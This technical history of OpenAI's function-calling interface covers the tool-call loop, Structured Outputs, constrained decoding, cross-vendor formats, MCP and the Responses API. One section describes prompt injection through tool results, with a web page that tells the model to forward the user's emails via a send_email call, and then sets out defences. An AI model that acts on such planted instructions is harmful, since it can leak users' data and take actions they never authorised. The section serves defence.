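# OpenAI function calling and the standard interface for tool use by language models

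## The 2023 release: how a model asks for a function to be run

Function calling, or tool calling, lets a language model trigger actions in other software. The model outputs a function's name and arguments, and a program outside the model reads them and may then run the function. OpenAI added the feature to its developer interface on 13 June 2023, and most companies that sell access to language models have since adopted something similar. Applications use it to fetch live data, query databases or send messages. Agents, programs in which a model calls tools repeatedly until a task is done, depend on it.

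A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. By itself it cannot look up today's weather or send an email. Developers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their program send a request over the internet and receive the model's text in reply. Programs commonly exchange data in JSON, a format of named fields such as `{"city": "Boston"}`. A companion notation, JSON Schema, specifies which fields a JSON object must have and the type of each. In early 2023, anyone who wanted a model to operate other software had to find a way to turn the model's prose into the exact fields the software needed.

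### Tools before June 2023

The usual workaround was to show the model a format in the prompt and hope the model followed it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a version that many developers copied. It gave a model a few worked examples, each a series of thoughts, actions and observations, and let the model continue the pattern on a new question. One set of actions worked on Wikipedia: `search[entity]` fetched the first five sentences of an article, `lookup[string]` found the next sentence containing the string, and `finish[answer]` ended the task.

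Access to real text helped reduce invented facts. The researchers checked 50 wrong answers by hand and traced none to hallucination, compared with 56% of wrong answers when the same model reasoned step by step without tools. But 47% of the failures with tools came from faulty reasoning, and the model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

In this scheme, the model only writes down the action. Simon Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, described in March of that year how an extra layer of software carries out the action and returns the result, and he built one from scratch. In the transcripts in his *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, the model writes `Action: wikipedia: England` and then PAUSE. His script then runs the search and gives the model the resulting text under the label "Observation".

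This method was fragile because the script had to find the word "Action" in the model's output. If the model left out the label or put the action inside a conversational sentence, the script found nothing to run. LangChain, a code library that packaged this pattern for developers, stopped with an error by default in such cases, as LangChain's *Handle parsing errors* explains. Developers could have the library send the error text back to the model for another try, but this required another request and relied on the same model getting the format right the second time.

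Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, took the format out of the prompt and trained it into the model. Their system, built on the 6.7-billion-parameter model GPT-J, wrote calls in the middle of its own sentences, for instance `[Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29]`. When the model produced the arrow, the surrounding software paused generation, ran the calculator, inserted the result and let the model carry on. To make the training data, the researchers had GPT-J propose calls at many points in ordinary web text, ran them all, and kept a call only if

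L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the following words once it has the call and its result, L⁻ is the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. A call survived, in other words, if its result made the rest of the text easier to predict. On three tests of factual recall the trained model beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. The catch was that it knew five tools, all fixed during training. A developer who rented access to somebody else's model could not add a sixth.

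OpenAI's own attempt, ChatGPT plugins, was in alpha and let ChatGPT call outside services. But plugins only extended ChatGPT, so developers of separate applications still had to extract actions from free text.

### The announcement

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced two models, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (the digits stand for 13 June). OpenAI had fine-tuned both (trained them further on examples) to detect from the user's input when a function call is needed and to respond with JSON that fits the function's signature. Developers used the feature through two new parameters of the Chat Completions API, OpenAI's interface for conversations with its models. `functions` described the available functions, and `function_call` could require the model to call a particular one.

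On the day of the release, Willison called it "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern", with models fine-tuned to execute it. That seems right. The loop of acting and observing already existed, but OpenAI trained the models to use the format, which each developer had previously set out in a prompt. It also put the call in a separate field of the reply, so that a program could find it without searching the text. Unlike Toolformer, the new models also accepted functions that were not in their training data, because the developer described them in each request.

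OpenAI named three uses. A chatbot could answer questions by calling tools, so a request to email Anya about coffee became a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body. A program could turn plain language into a query, so "Who are my top ten customers this month?" became a call to `get_customers_by_revenue` with two dates and a limit. A developer could extract data from text by defining a function such as `extract_people_data`, whose arguments were a list of names, birthdays and locations.

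When function calling is used to extract data, nobody needs to run the function. The model fills in the function's schema like a form. Willison did not fully appreciate this until the next day, when he found code by Kyle McDonald that used a function definition to extract a fixed set of facts from news articles from the Los Angeles police.

OpenAI promised that all this would work "more reliably" but gave no figures. The cautious wording was fair, since Microsoft's 2024 guide for its own customers using the same models, *How to use function calling with Azure OpenAI Service (Preview)*, still warned that the JSON might be invalid and that a model might call an undefined function. Strict mode, a later setting that forces the arguments to match the schema, fixed part of this.

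### One weather question in five steps

OpenAI's current guide to function calling divides the exchange into five steps, which fit the 2023 version just as well. In OpenAI's launch example, slightly shortened here, a user asks what the weather is like in Boston.

The developer's program first sends the model the user's question and a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and a schema for the arguments.

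```json
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for one city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "City and state, such as Boston, MA"
      },
      "unit": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

In the second step the model replies. The field that normally holds its text is empty, and the reply contains a call instead:

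```json
{
  "function_call": {
    "name": "get_current_weather",
    "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Boston, MA\"}"
  }
}
```

Another field, `finish_reason`, has the value `function_call`, so the program can tell a call from an answer. The model left out the unit, which the schema allows. The arguments arrive as a JSON string inside the JSON response, and the program still has to parse that string, which is the remaining step where badly formed output could cause an error.

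The third step happens entirely on the developer's side. The program reads the function's name and arguments, contacts a weather service the developer chose, and gets back a report of 22 degrees Celsius and sunny skies.

For the fourth step the program makes a second request to the model. It sends the conversation again, now with the model's call and the tool result added, because the model needs all of it to write an answer:

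```json
{
  "role": "function",
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "content": "{\"temperature\": 22, \"unit\": \"celsius\", \"sky\": \"sunny\"}"
}
```

The function's result also goes back to the model as text. *GPT Function Call* (leehanchung, 2023), a September 2023 walk-through of the same question, converts whatever the function returned into a string and attaches it. An error message works equally well, since the model continues from whatever string it receives.

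The fifth step is the answer to the user:

```json
{ "content": "It is sunny in Boston right now, at 22 degrees Celsius." }
```

The model never ran anything. It had no connection to the weather service and produced only text, some of which named a function. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* (2023), a code tutorial, says that the API "will not actually execute any function calls" and leaves that to developers. If the developer's program ignores the call, nothing happens. The program can also check the arguments, refuse the call, or ask the user before going ahead. Most of the protection available to a developer comes from what the program does between the second step and the third.

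The model receives function definitions as text. According to OpenAI, its servers insert them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, in a syntax on which OpenAI has trained the model. The definitions therefore count against the model's context limit, and OpenAI bills them as input with every request that includes them. In *OpenAI function calling*, a lesson on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI, the instructor removes the only function, which is for weather, from a short request, and the prompt shrinks to 15 tokens because the definition made up most of it. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, for accuracy as well as cost, though it calls this a soft suggestion.

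The wording of a function's definition matters as much as the wording of a prompt. OpenAI recommends an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only its definition. OpenAI's tutorial includes the name of every table and column in a music database in the description of a single argument, so that the model can write a database query that fits them.

### Two cities at once

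Suppose the user asks about the weather in Boston and Paris. The June format allowed only one function call per reply, so the model would return a call for Boston, receive the result, return a call for Paris, receive that result and then answer. This takes three API requests, where two would be enough if one reply could contain both calls. Each extra city would add another request.

At its developer conference on 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced models that could put several calls in one message. Its example was a driver who says "open the car window and turn off the A/C". For the two cities, the reply now looks like this:

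```json
{
  "tool_calls": [
    {
      "id": "call_1",
      "type": "function",
      "function": {
        "name": "get_current_weather",
        "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Boston, MA\"}"
      }
    },
    {
      "id": "call_2",
      "type": "function",
      "function": {
        "name": "get_current_weather",
        "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Paris, France\"}"
      }
    }
  ]
}
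```

The program can run both calls at the same time and return both results in the next request. Each result repeats the identifier of the call it answers:

```json
[
  { "role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_1", "content": "22 C, sunny" },
  { "role": "tool", "tool_call_id": "call_2", "content": "15 C, rain" }
]
```

In June, the function's name was enough to label a result, but it can't distinguish between the results of two calls to the same function. The need for identifiers is even clearer in OpenAI's *Assistants Function Calling*, where a question about San Francisco produces one call for the temperature and one for the chance of rain. The program sends back the bare values 57 and 0.06, so only the identifiers show which value belongs to which call.

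OpenAI also replaced the `functions` parameter with `tools`, and `function_call` with `tool_choice`. Each definition now sat inside a wrapper that declared its type, which in 2023 was always "function". A user in the forum thread *Functions VS Tools* quoted OpenAI's reference as saying that no other type of tool was available yet. The wrapper allowed for other types, and OpenAI later added one that takes free text instead of JSON. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's current reference for the interface, still lists the old parameters and marks them as deprecated.

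Making several calls in one turn saves time but doesn't improve the quality of the results. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a user asks for the weather and the time in San Francisco, Tokyo and Paris, and the model replies with six calls, requesting all temperatures in Celsius. The sample weather function stores San Francisco's temperature as 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and when the call specifies Celsius, it changes the label without converting the number. Although every message in the exchange follows the format, the model reports that San Francisco is at "72°C (quite warm!)".

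### Forcing a call, or forbidding one

Left alone, the model settles whether to call a function, and which. The `tool_choice` setting lets the developer override that.

| Setting | What the model can output |
|---|---|
| `"auto"` | A text answer, or one or more calls (the default when the request includes tools) |
| `"required"` | At least one call, to any of the tools |
| One named function | A call to that function |
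| `"none"` | A text answer only |

Three of these existed in June 2023 under the older parameter name. OpenAI added `"required"` on 29 April 2024, according to its *Changelog*. Since 6 June 2024, developers have been able to set `parallel_tool_calls` to false, which limits the model to one call per turn.

When a program forces a call, the model must fill in the arguments even if the conversation doesn't contain them. The DeepLearning.AI instructor twice forced a call to the weather function with a message unrelated to weather, and both times the model made up the location San Francisco. In OpenAI's tutorial, a user asks for a weather report for Toronto while the program forces a function that returns a forecast for a given number of days. The user didn't say how many days, so the model supplied five. When the program let the model choose, it called the function for current weather, which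 doesn't need a number of days.

Under `"auto"`, the model can also ask the user for missing information. The tutorial's system message tells it not to guess at values, and when the user asks about today's weather without naming a place, the model asks which city and which unit. Under `"none"`, when the user asks for the current temperature in Toronto, the model replies that it has no live access and lists some weather websites. A forced call therefore suits extraction, where the prompt already contains the text needed to fill in the arguments, but in a chatbot it encourages the model to make up missing values.

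### Instructions inside a tool result

OpenAI also warned in the launch announcement that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct the model to perform unintended actions, and it pointed to a proof-of-concept exploit that did this. Willison observed that this was prompt injection, though OpenAI had not used the term.

The attack is possible because, in the fourth step of the loop, a tool result enters the conversation as text and the model continues from the whole conversation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to forward the user's latest emails to some address. The model may summarise the instruction, or it may follow it and, if the developer has supplied a `send_email` function, produce a valid call to that function. The tool result carries a label that distinguishes it from the user's words, but the label is only more input to the model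 and does not stop it from acting on the text that follows.

OpenAI advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or buying something. The first recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds, because a trustworthy tool can return untrustworthy text. An email reader that works as intended will still deliver messages from strangers. Confirmation is more reliable because the developer's program enforces it and text can't override it, but it only works if the user reads what they approve. Microsoft repeated both recommendations and added that each function should have the least access it needs. For example, an application that only looks things up in a database should not have permission to write to it, which limits the damage a hijacked call can do there.

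More than three years later, OpenAI was still adding checks on function calls. On 30 October 2026 it added an option to its Agents API, a service that runs agents for developers, that has a model approve or deny certain tool requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. This is indirect evidence about prompt injection, since the check covers risky requests of any origin, but it suggests that OpenAI does not leave safety to the judgement of the model that makes the call. The option also gives a model the decision that the 2023 advice gave to the user. If the reviewing model reads the same conversation, it presumably reads any planted instruction too.

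## Structured Outputs: forcing the arguments to match the schema

For nearly fourteen months after function calling launched, OpenAI did not guarantee that a call would match its definition. The arguments could be broken JSON, leave out a required field, or give the temperature unit as "kelvin" when the definition allowed only Celsius and Fahrenheit. Willison wrote in *OpenAI*, an August 2024 blog post, that calls usually came out right in his experience but that there was always a chance of failure. Developers therefore checked each call against the schema and repeated the request if the check failed. Even a low failure rate adds up when an agent makes many calls. If one call in fifty is malformed, a run of fifty calls has a 64% chance of including at least one malformed call.

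### From valid JSON to the right JSON

In November 2023, OpenAI released JSON mode as a partial fix. It makes the reply valid JSON but doesn't make it match a particular schema. A developer who asks who won the World Series and wants a field called `winner` may get one called `team`, and a program that looks for `winner` will then fail. Developers must also tell the model to write JSON. Without that instruction, the model may produce spaces, which are legal in JSON, until it reaches the token limit. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, the API rejects any request that doesn't contain the word "JSON", so that developers don't forget the instruction.

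Structured Outputs forces the model's output to match the developer's schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced it on 6 August 2024. OpenAI's changelog gives the same date, though an OpenAI help page wrongly puts the launch in June. Developers can apply it to a tool call by setting `strict: true` in the tool definition, or to the model's ordinary reply by putting a schema in the `response_format` parameter. The `response_format` version suits data extraction, for which developers had been defining functions they never meant to run. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, pointed out that they no longer had to pretend that such a function had run and send back `{"success": true}`.

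OpenAI tested two models, both long since replaced, on its own set of complex schemas. The June 2023 model gpt-4-0613 scored under 40%. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. The perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the software no longer allowed a mismatch. It also covers only the form of the output, and OpenAI warned in the same post that the values could still be wrong.

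### How constrained decoding works

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the server picks one. Normally it can pick any of them, including a curly brace where JSON doesn't allow one.

With Structured Outputs, the server converts the developer's schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. It processes the grammar into a form it can search quickly and caches the result for later requests. After every token, it uses the grammar and the text so far to determine which tokens may come next. In OpenAI's example, the schema has a single numeric field called `value`. The output may begin with `{` or `{"`, but once the model has written `{"val`, the next token cannot be `{`.

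The server then sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

p′(t) = p(t) m(t) / Σ p(u) m(u)

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 if the grammar allows that token and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose a weather function takes a number of days, and the user asks about the next seven. The model has written `"days":`, so the next token has to start a number, but the model puts most of its probability on a quotation mark, perhaps because it is about to write `"seven"`.

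| Token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` | 0.6 | No | 0 |
| `1` | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 |
| `7` | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 |

The argument is now certain to be a number, but three times out of four it will start with the wrong digit. Masking can't correct this because it preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens, so `1` is still three times as likely as `7`. If the model was about to write `"seven"`, the mask has excluded a correct answer because of its type.

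Libraries such as Outlines and jsonformer used this technique before OpenAI did, on models that developers ran themselves, and OpenAI credited them. Many such tools used a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as each token arrives. That is enough for the `value` schema, but not for a recursive schema, in which an object can contain more objects of its own kind. OpenAI gave the example of a web page whose components each hold a list of child components, which can have their own children. To close all the brackets correctly, the software has to track how many are open. A finite state machine can only do this through its current state, so a fixed number of states can't track unlimited depth. A developer could write out separate states for five levels, but the machine could not handle a sixth. A rule in a context-free grammar can refer to itself, so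 one rule for "component" covers any depth.

### The rules of strict mode and the remaining failures

Strict mode accepts only part of JSON Schema. Every object must set `additionalProperties` to false, which rules out fields the developer didn't list, and every listed field must be required. The 2023 weather definition would fail on both counts, since it didn't set `additionalProperties` to false and left `unit` optional. To keep `unit` optional in effect, a developer marks it as required but lets it be either a string or null, so the model can write null instead of leaving the field out. The top level must be an object, and a schema can have at most 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting.

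On 20 May 2025 OpenAI lifted some of the original restrictions by adding support for string patterns and for ranges on numbers and arrays. A schema can now require a username to start with @ or a temperature to be between −130 and 130, which rules out some wrong values as well as wrong types. Very large schemas remain a problem across the industry. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from documents. None of the models produced valid output for company filings, which used a schema of 369 fields, either in structured mode or with the schema in the prompt.

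The guarantee also has exceptions. A model can still refuse an unsafe request, in which case the reply carries a separate `refusal` field for the program to check. The output can also hit the token limit halfway through an object, leaving the JSON incomplete. Sanders described a worse version of this, in which the model gets stuck printing technically valid output without ever closing the object, so the developer waits up to a minute and pays for the useless tokens. In his words, failures are "rarer but more catastrophic". He suggested that a developer with an especially difficult schema might prefer frequent, quick failures and leave strict mode off, though he thought strict mode was the right choice in 99% of cases.

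At launch, the first request with a new schema was also slow because the server had to build the grammar, which typically took under ten seconds but could take a minute for complex schemas. It is unclear whether this delay still affects all models, because one passage in OpenAI's guide limits it to fine-tuned models while others don't mention that limit.

The most awkward restriction in 2024 was that strict mode didn't work with parallel calls. If the model called a weather function for both Boston and Paris in one reply, the arguments might not match the schema, so developers had to choose between the speed of parallel calls and a guaranteed match. OpenAI lifted this restriction in the May 2025 update, except for fine-tuned models. When a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI still turns strict mode off for those calls.

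The default for `strict` depends on the API. In the Responses API, OpenAI's 2025 interface for agents and tools, the server tries to convert the schema to strict form when the developer doesn't set `strict`. If it can't, it falls back to best effort and reports `strict: false` in the response. Chat Completions is non-strict unless the developer sets `strict: true`. If a developer sets `strict: true` with a schema that breaks the rules, OpenAI rejects the request with an error. Tool calls with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol work only through the Responses API, so strict mode is the default on those models wherever the schema permits it. A developer who moves an old application to the Responses API should probably check the `strict` field in the response, because the fallback raises no error.

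### Custom tools

JSON is sometimes an awkward format for arguments. To pass a Python program as an argument, a model has to put it inside a JSON string, with a backslash before every double quotation mark and a code for every line break. On 7 August 2025, alongside the GPT-5 models, OpenAI released custom tools, which take plain text instead of JSON. Developers could constrain this text with their own context-free grammar, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*.

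The grammar can be a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) or a set of rules written in Lark notation. A short Lark grammar can, for instance, limit the input to numbers joined by plus and minus signs. The server enforces either kind with the same masking it uses for JSON.

A grammar can enforce an argument's format without ensuring that its value makes sense, as one of OpenAI's own examples shows. A tool that saves timestamps uses a regular expression for dates such as "August 7th 2025 at 10AM". The pattern accepts any one or two digits for the day, so "February 99th 2025 at 10AM" would also pass. The tool's description specifies 24-hour time, but the pattern only permits hours from 1 to 12 followed by AM or PM, so no call that matches the pattern can follow the description.

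OpenAI advises developers to keep grammars simple. The API may reject a grammar that is too complex, and an awkward one can force the model to produce text unlike its training data. The output may then be long or repetitive and make no sense, even though it obeys the grammar. OpenAI's suggested fixes include tightening the grammar, explaining it in the tool's description and raising the model's reasoning effort.

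### Does a forced format harm reasoning?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that five models generally did worse on maths word problems, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking shuffled objects when they had to answer in a set format. Stricter enforcement tended to lower performance further. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, and it gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a large boost on picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases.

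Part of the damage had a mundane cause. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field every single time. A model writes from left to right, so it had committed to an answer before doing any reasoning. Structured Outputs prevents this if the developer lists the reasoning field first, because the fields come out in the schema's order. Tam and colleagues also tested the new feature on GPT-4o mini, and most of the loss disappeared:

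| Task (% correct) | Free text | JSON mode | Structured Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 94.6 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Shuffled objects | 82.9 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Last letters | 83.1 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

In all three rows, the gap between free text and Structured Outputs is smaller than the variation in free-text scores across prompt wordings, so I would not treat it as strong evidence that either one is better.

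The company that makes Outlines, .txt, published Kurt's rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*, on 20 November 2024. Kurt objected that the free-text and JSON conditions had used different prompts. One of the JSON prompts included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, give a schema or mention JSON. Kurt also objected to the scoring, which used a second model to extract the answer from each reply. On one set of recorded replies from Llama 3 8B, a strict pattern for "answer is" followed by four letters found the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 57% for the second model and 61% for a few looser patterns that Kurt wrote by hand. The free-text score therefore depended heavily on the extraction method, and extraction didn't require a second model.

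Kurt then reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on each: 78% against 77% on maths, 77% against 73% on last letters and 44% against 41% on shuffled objects. The rerun is only weak evidence that structure helps, because the company sells this technology and the margins are small. The four-point lead on last letters, for example, amounts to six of 150 questions. But the rerun is good evidence that the large losses came from the prompts.

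A later paper, *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models (models anyone can download) on maths, science and logic questions. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. The scores of three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, barely fell or even rose when the prompt asked for a format.

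In one case, though, GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59 points. The decoder was enforcing a grammar for XML, another data format, and the score fell because the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Its score did not fall with JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON, so developers have reason to test a custom grammar before relying on it.

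Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that enforcement can't make a correct answer less likely if that answer fits the grammar. Each mask divides the probability of the answer's next token by the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1. In the example of the seven days, the probability of `7` rose from 0.1 to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Across the eleven open models they tested, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and expected format were the same.

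However, the proof assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same and that a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong. Much of the dispute is about the second assumption. If a lenient marker accepts `"seven"`, the unconstrained model in the example could be right up to 70% of the time, and the constrained one only 25%. Tam and colleagues marked leniently. Strict marking is usually fairer for function calls, because a program that expects a number generally can't use a word.

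*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reported less favorable results for enforcement on three open models. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b (a noisy figure) and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen result is close to the figure of about 2 points that Lee and colleagues found for the same model, so most of the disagreement comes from Llama. It is therefore sensible to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on the model in question.

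Where there is a loss, letting the model reason before it formats usually recovers most of it. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format, which significantly improved 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened two. Letting the model think first in a hidden scratchpad improved 43 but worsened 11. OpenAI's reasoning models already reason first, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Strict mode constrains only the arguments that follow, so the loss for function calls is probably smaller than these tests suggest. This is an inference, and Lee and colleagues caution against extending their results to function calling, where the format is part of what makes an answer correct.

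## How one company's format became a convention

Within a year of OpenAI launching function calling, its main competitors had it too. Google included it when it opened the Gemini API to developers on 13 December 2023. The French company Mistral AI added it with its Mistral Large model on 26 February 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the feature "tool use". It released the feature in public beta on 4 April 2024 and moved it out of beta on 30 May.

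Mistral stayed close to OpenAI's field names, while Google and Anthropic designed their own formats. Programs for running open-weight models mostly copied OpenAI's format. vLLM, an open-source server, offered an OpenAI-compatible interface from its public launch in June 2023. Ollama, which runs models on a personal computer, copied the Chat Completions API on 8 February 2024 and added support for tool calls on 25 July.

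### Why copying paid

A developer with a working application had already written code to build OpenAI's requests and read its replies, usually with OpenAI's own client library. That library has a setting for the server's address, so the developer can switch to another provider that accepts the same requests by changing only the address, the access key and the model's name. APIYI, which resells access to several vendors' models, shows this approach in its documentation. Its sample code loads OpenAI's library, points it at APIYI's server and defines a `get_weather` tool in the Chat Completions format.

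The saving grows with the number of providers. Ten applications that each support eight providers need 80 adapters if every provider has its own format. With a shared format, each application and each provider needs one implementation, for a total of 18.

A provider that copied the format could also support software that other people had built for it. Concentrate, a small vendor, offers a "drop-in replacement for OpenAI" for coding tools such as Cursor and OpenCode, according to its documentation page *Chat Completions*. OpenAI also benefited from the copies. Its Agents SDK, a code library released in March 2025, also works with other providers' models if they follow the Chat Completions standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new tools for building AI agents*. Google added OpenAI-compatible endpoints alongside its own format in November 2024, and Anthropic did the same in early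 2025.

Compatible servers can still behave differently. Chen, Jalil and Cocker (2026), in *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs*, note that such providers may differ in model names, capabilities and limits, and that applications have to handle these differences. For example, `strict: true` guarantees nothing if a server accepts the setting but ignores it.

### The same call in three formats

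Function calling works in much the same way in most open and closed models, as Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, observe. The differences are easiest to see in a single call, here the one for the weather in Boston. In OpenAI's Responses API it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "get_current_weather",
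  "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Boston, MA\"}"
}
```

Anthropic's Messages API returns this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_1",
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "input": { "location": "Boston, MA" }
}
```

And Google's `generateContent` interface returns this:

```json
{
  "functionCall": {
    "name": "get_current_weather",
    "args": { "location": "Boston, MA" }
  }
}
```

All three companies use the same exchange as in 2023: a definition with a schema, a call and a returned result. The field names and the place for the result vary:

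| | OpenAI (Responses) | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema in the definition | `parameters` | `input_schema` | `parameters` |
| Arguments | A string | An object | An object |
| Place for the result | A separate `function_call_output` item | A `tool_result` block in a user message | A `functionResponse` part in a user message |
| Link from result to call | `call_id` | `tool_use_id` | Function name, plus an identifier if the call has one |

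The JSON string that holds a call's arguments is left over from OpenAI's 2023 format. Oracle serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through the Responses format, and its sample code still has to parse the string with `json.loads(item.arguments)`. With Anthropic and Google, the program receives the arguments as an object.

Software that translates between the formats can rename fields easily, but tool results take more care. Chat Completions takes a separate message for each result, while Anthropic requires the results of parallel calls together in the next user message, so the software has to collect them first. OpenAI's `"required"` setting, which forces a call, corresponds to `any` in Anthropic's format and `ANY` in Google's.

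### What an open-weight model writes

An open-weight model writes a tool call as text with markers it learned in training, rather than producing any of these formats directly. The markers vary between model families. Qwen models put a JSON object between an opening and a closing tag. Mistral's models write a special token and then a JSON list. Llama 3.1 can write a bare JSON object with the arguments under the key `parameters` instead of `arguments`. OpenAI's gpt-oss models address a message to a recipient such as `functions.get_current_weather`.

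Two pieces of software hide this from the developer. The first is a chat template, a short script that comes with the model's weights and turns the messages and tool definitions into the exact text layout used in training. The second is a parser on the server, which looks for the model's markers in the output, extracts the name and arguments, and puts them in the `tool_calls` field of a Chat Completions reply. If the operator chooses the wrong parser for a model, the call can arrive as ordinary text, and the developer's program won't recognize it as a call.

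Willison's script had this problem in early 2023, but it now arises on the server instead of in the developer's program. Training models on fixed markers reduces the problem. Ye and colleagues tested eight open models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and found that, on average, 3.4% of outputs could not be parsed as function calls. Constrained decoding can prevent such errors, but it has to follow each model's own markers. For gpt-oss, vLLM contributors proposed two changes to enforce `tool_choice: "required"`, one for Chat Completions and one for the Responses API.

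### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released on 25 November 2024, standardises how applications find and access tools, so developers don't have to write a new connection for every service. Someone who runs a weather service, for example, can put an MCP server in front of it. An application gets the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools from that server and passes them to the model as tool definitions. The model still requests a tool with an ordinary function call, which the application forwards to the server, and the result goes back to the model.

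OpenAI added support for remote MCP servers to the Responses API on 20 May 2025. OpenAI's servers contact the MCP server directly, without first returning the call to the developer's program. This saves a round trip, but the program can't check the arguments before the call runs unless the developer requires approval for those calls.

### The Responses API

By then OpenAI was moving away from the format others had copied. On 11 March 2025 it had released the Responses API, which combined features of Chat Completions and the Assistants API, an older interface that kept conversations on OpenAI's servers.

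A Chat Completions conversation is a list of messages, and a function call is a field inside one of them. The Responses API uses a list of items, each with a type. A message is one type, and reasoning, calls and results have their own:

```json
[
  { "type": "reasoning", "summary": [], "encrypted_content": "..." },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "name": "get_current_weather",
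    "arguments": "{\"location\": \"Boston, MA\"}"
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call_output",
    "call_id": "call_1",
    "output": "22 C, sunny"
  }
]
```

The reasoning item matters most for agents. OpenAI's Chat Completions format has no place for a model's hidden reasoning, so the next request includes the model's tool call and the result but not the reasoning behind the call. With the Responses API, the developer can let OpenAI store the reasoning and refer to it with `previous_response_id`, or send the encrypted item back with the next request. OpenAI bills for the earlier input either way. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, and later models reuse reasoning from all earlier turns by default. For older models, the default is the current turn, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

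OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* reports that switching improved results by 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with the same prompt and setup. Use of cached input, which is cheaper, improved by 40% to 80%. Both figures come from OpenAI's internal tests. If they hold up elsewhere, lower cost is probably a better reason to switch than higher scores.

### Open Responses

On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced Open Responses, an open-source specification that lets other providers implement the new format. Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, called it the standardisation effort he had most wanted for language models. He had hoped for a standard based on Chat Completions, since so many products had already cloned it, but he accepted the choice of the Responses API because it was designed with reasoning in mind.

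The launch partners included Hugging Face, Vercel, OpenRouter, LM Studio, Ollama and vLLM, so the specification had support from much of the software that serves open-weight models. The project's website, Open Responses, also lists Nvidia, Databricks, Red Hat, AWS and Llama Stack, but not Anthropic or Google. Developers can still reach Claude and Gemini through an intermediary such as OpenRouter, which offers many vendors' models through one interface and can translate the requests.

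Open Responses' *Specification* sets out the items, the events a server sends while it generates a reply, and the rules for tools. The `allowed_tools` rule limits which tools the model may call in a given request. Suppose an application has defined `get_latest_sales_report` and `send_email` but needs only the report for now. It leaves both definitions in the request, so that the server can reuse its cached copy of the prompt, and lists only `get_latest_sales_report` in `allowed_tools`. The server must then reject or suppress any call to `send_email`. This protects against some prompt injection, because a planted instruction can't make the server accept a call to a tool that isn't on the list.

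Providers can add their own item types if they put their name in front, as in `openai:web_search_call`. According to the specification, these additions make software less portable, and other servers may be unable to interpret a conversation that contains them.

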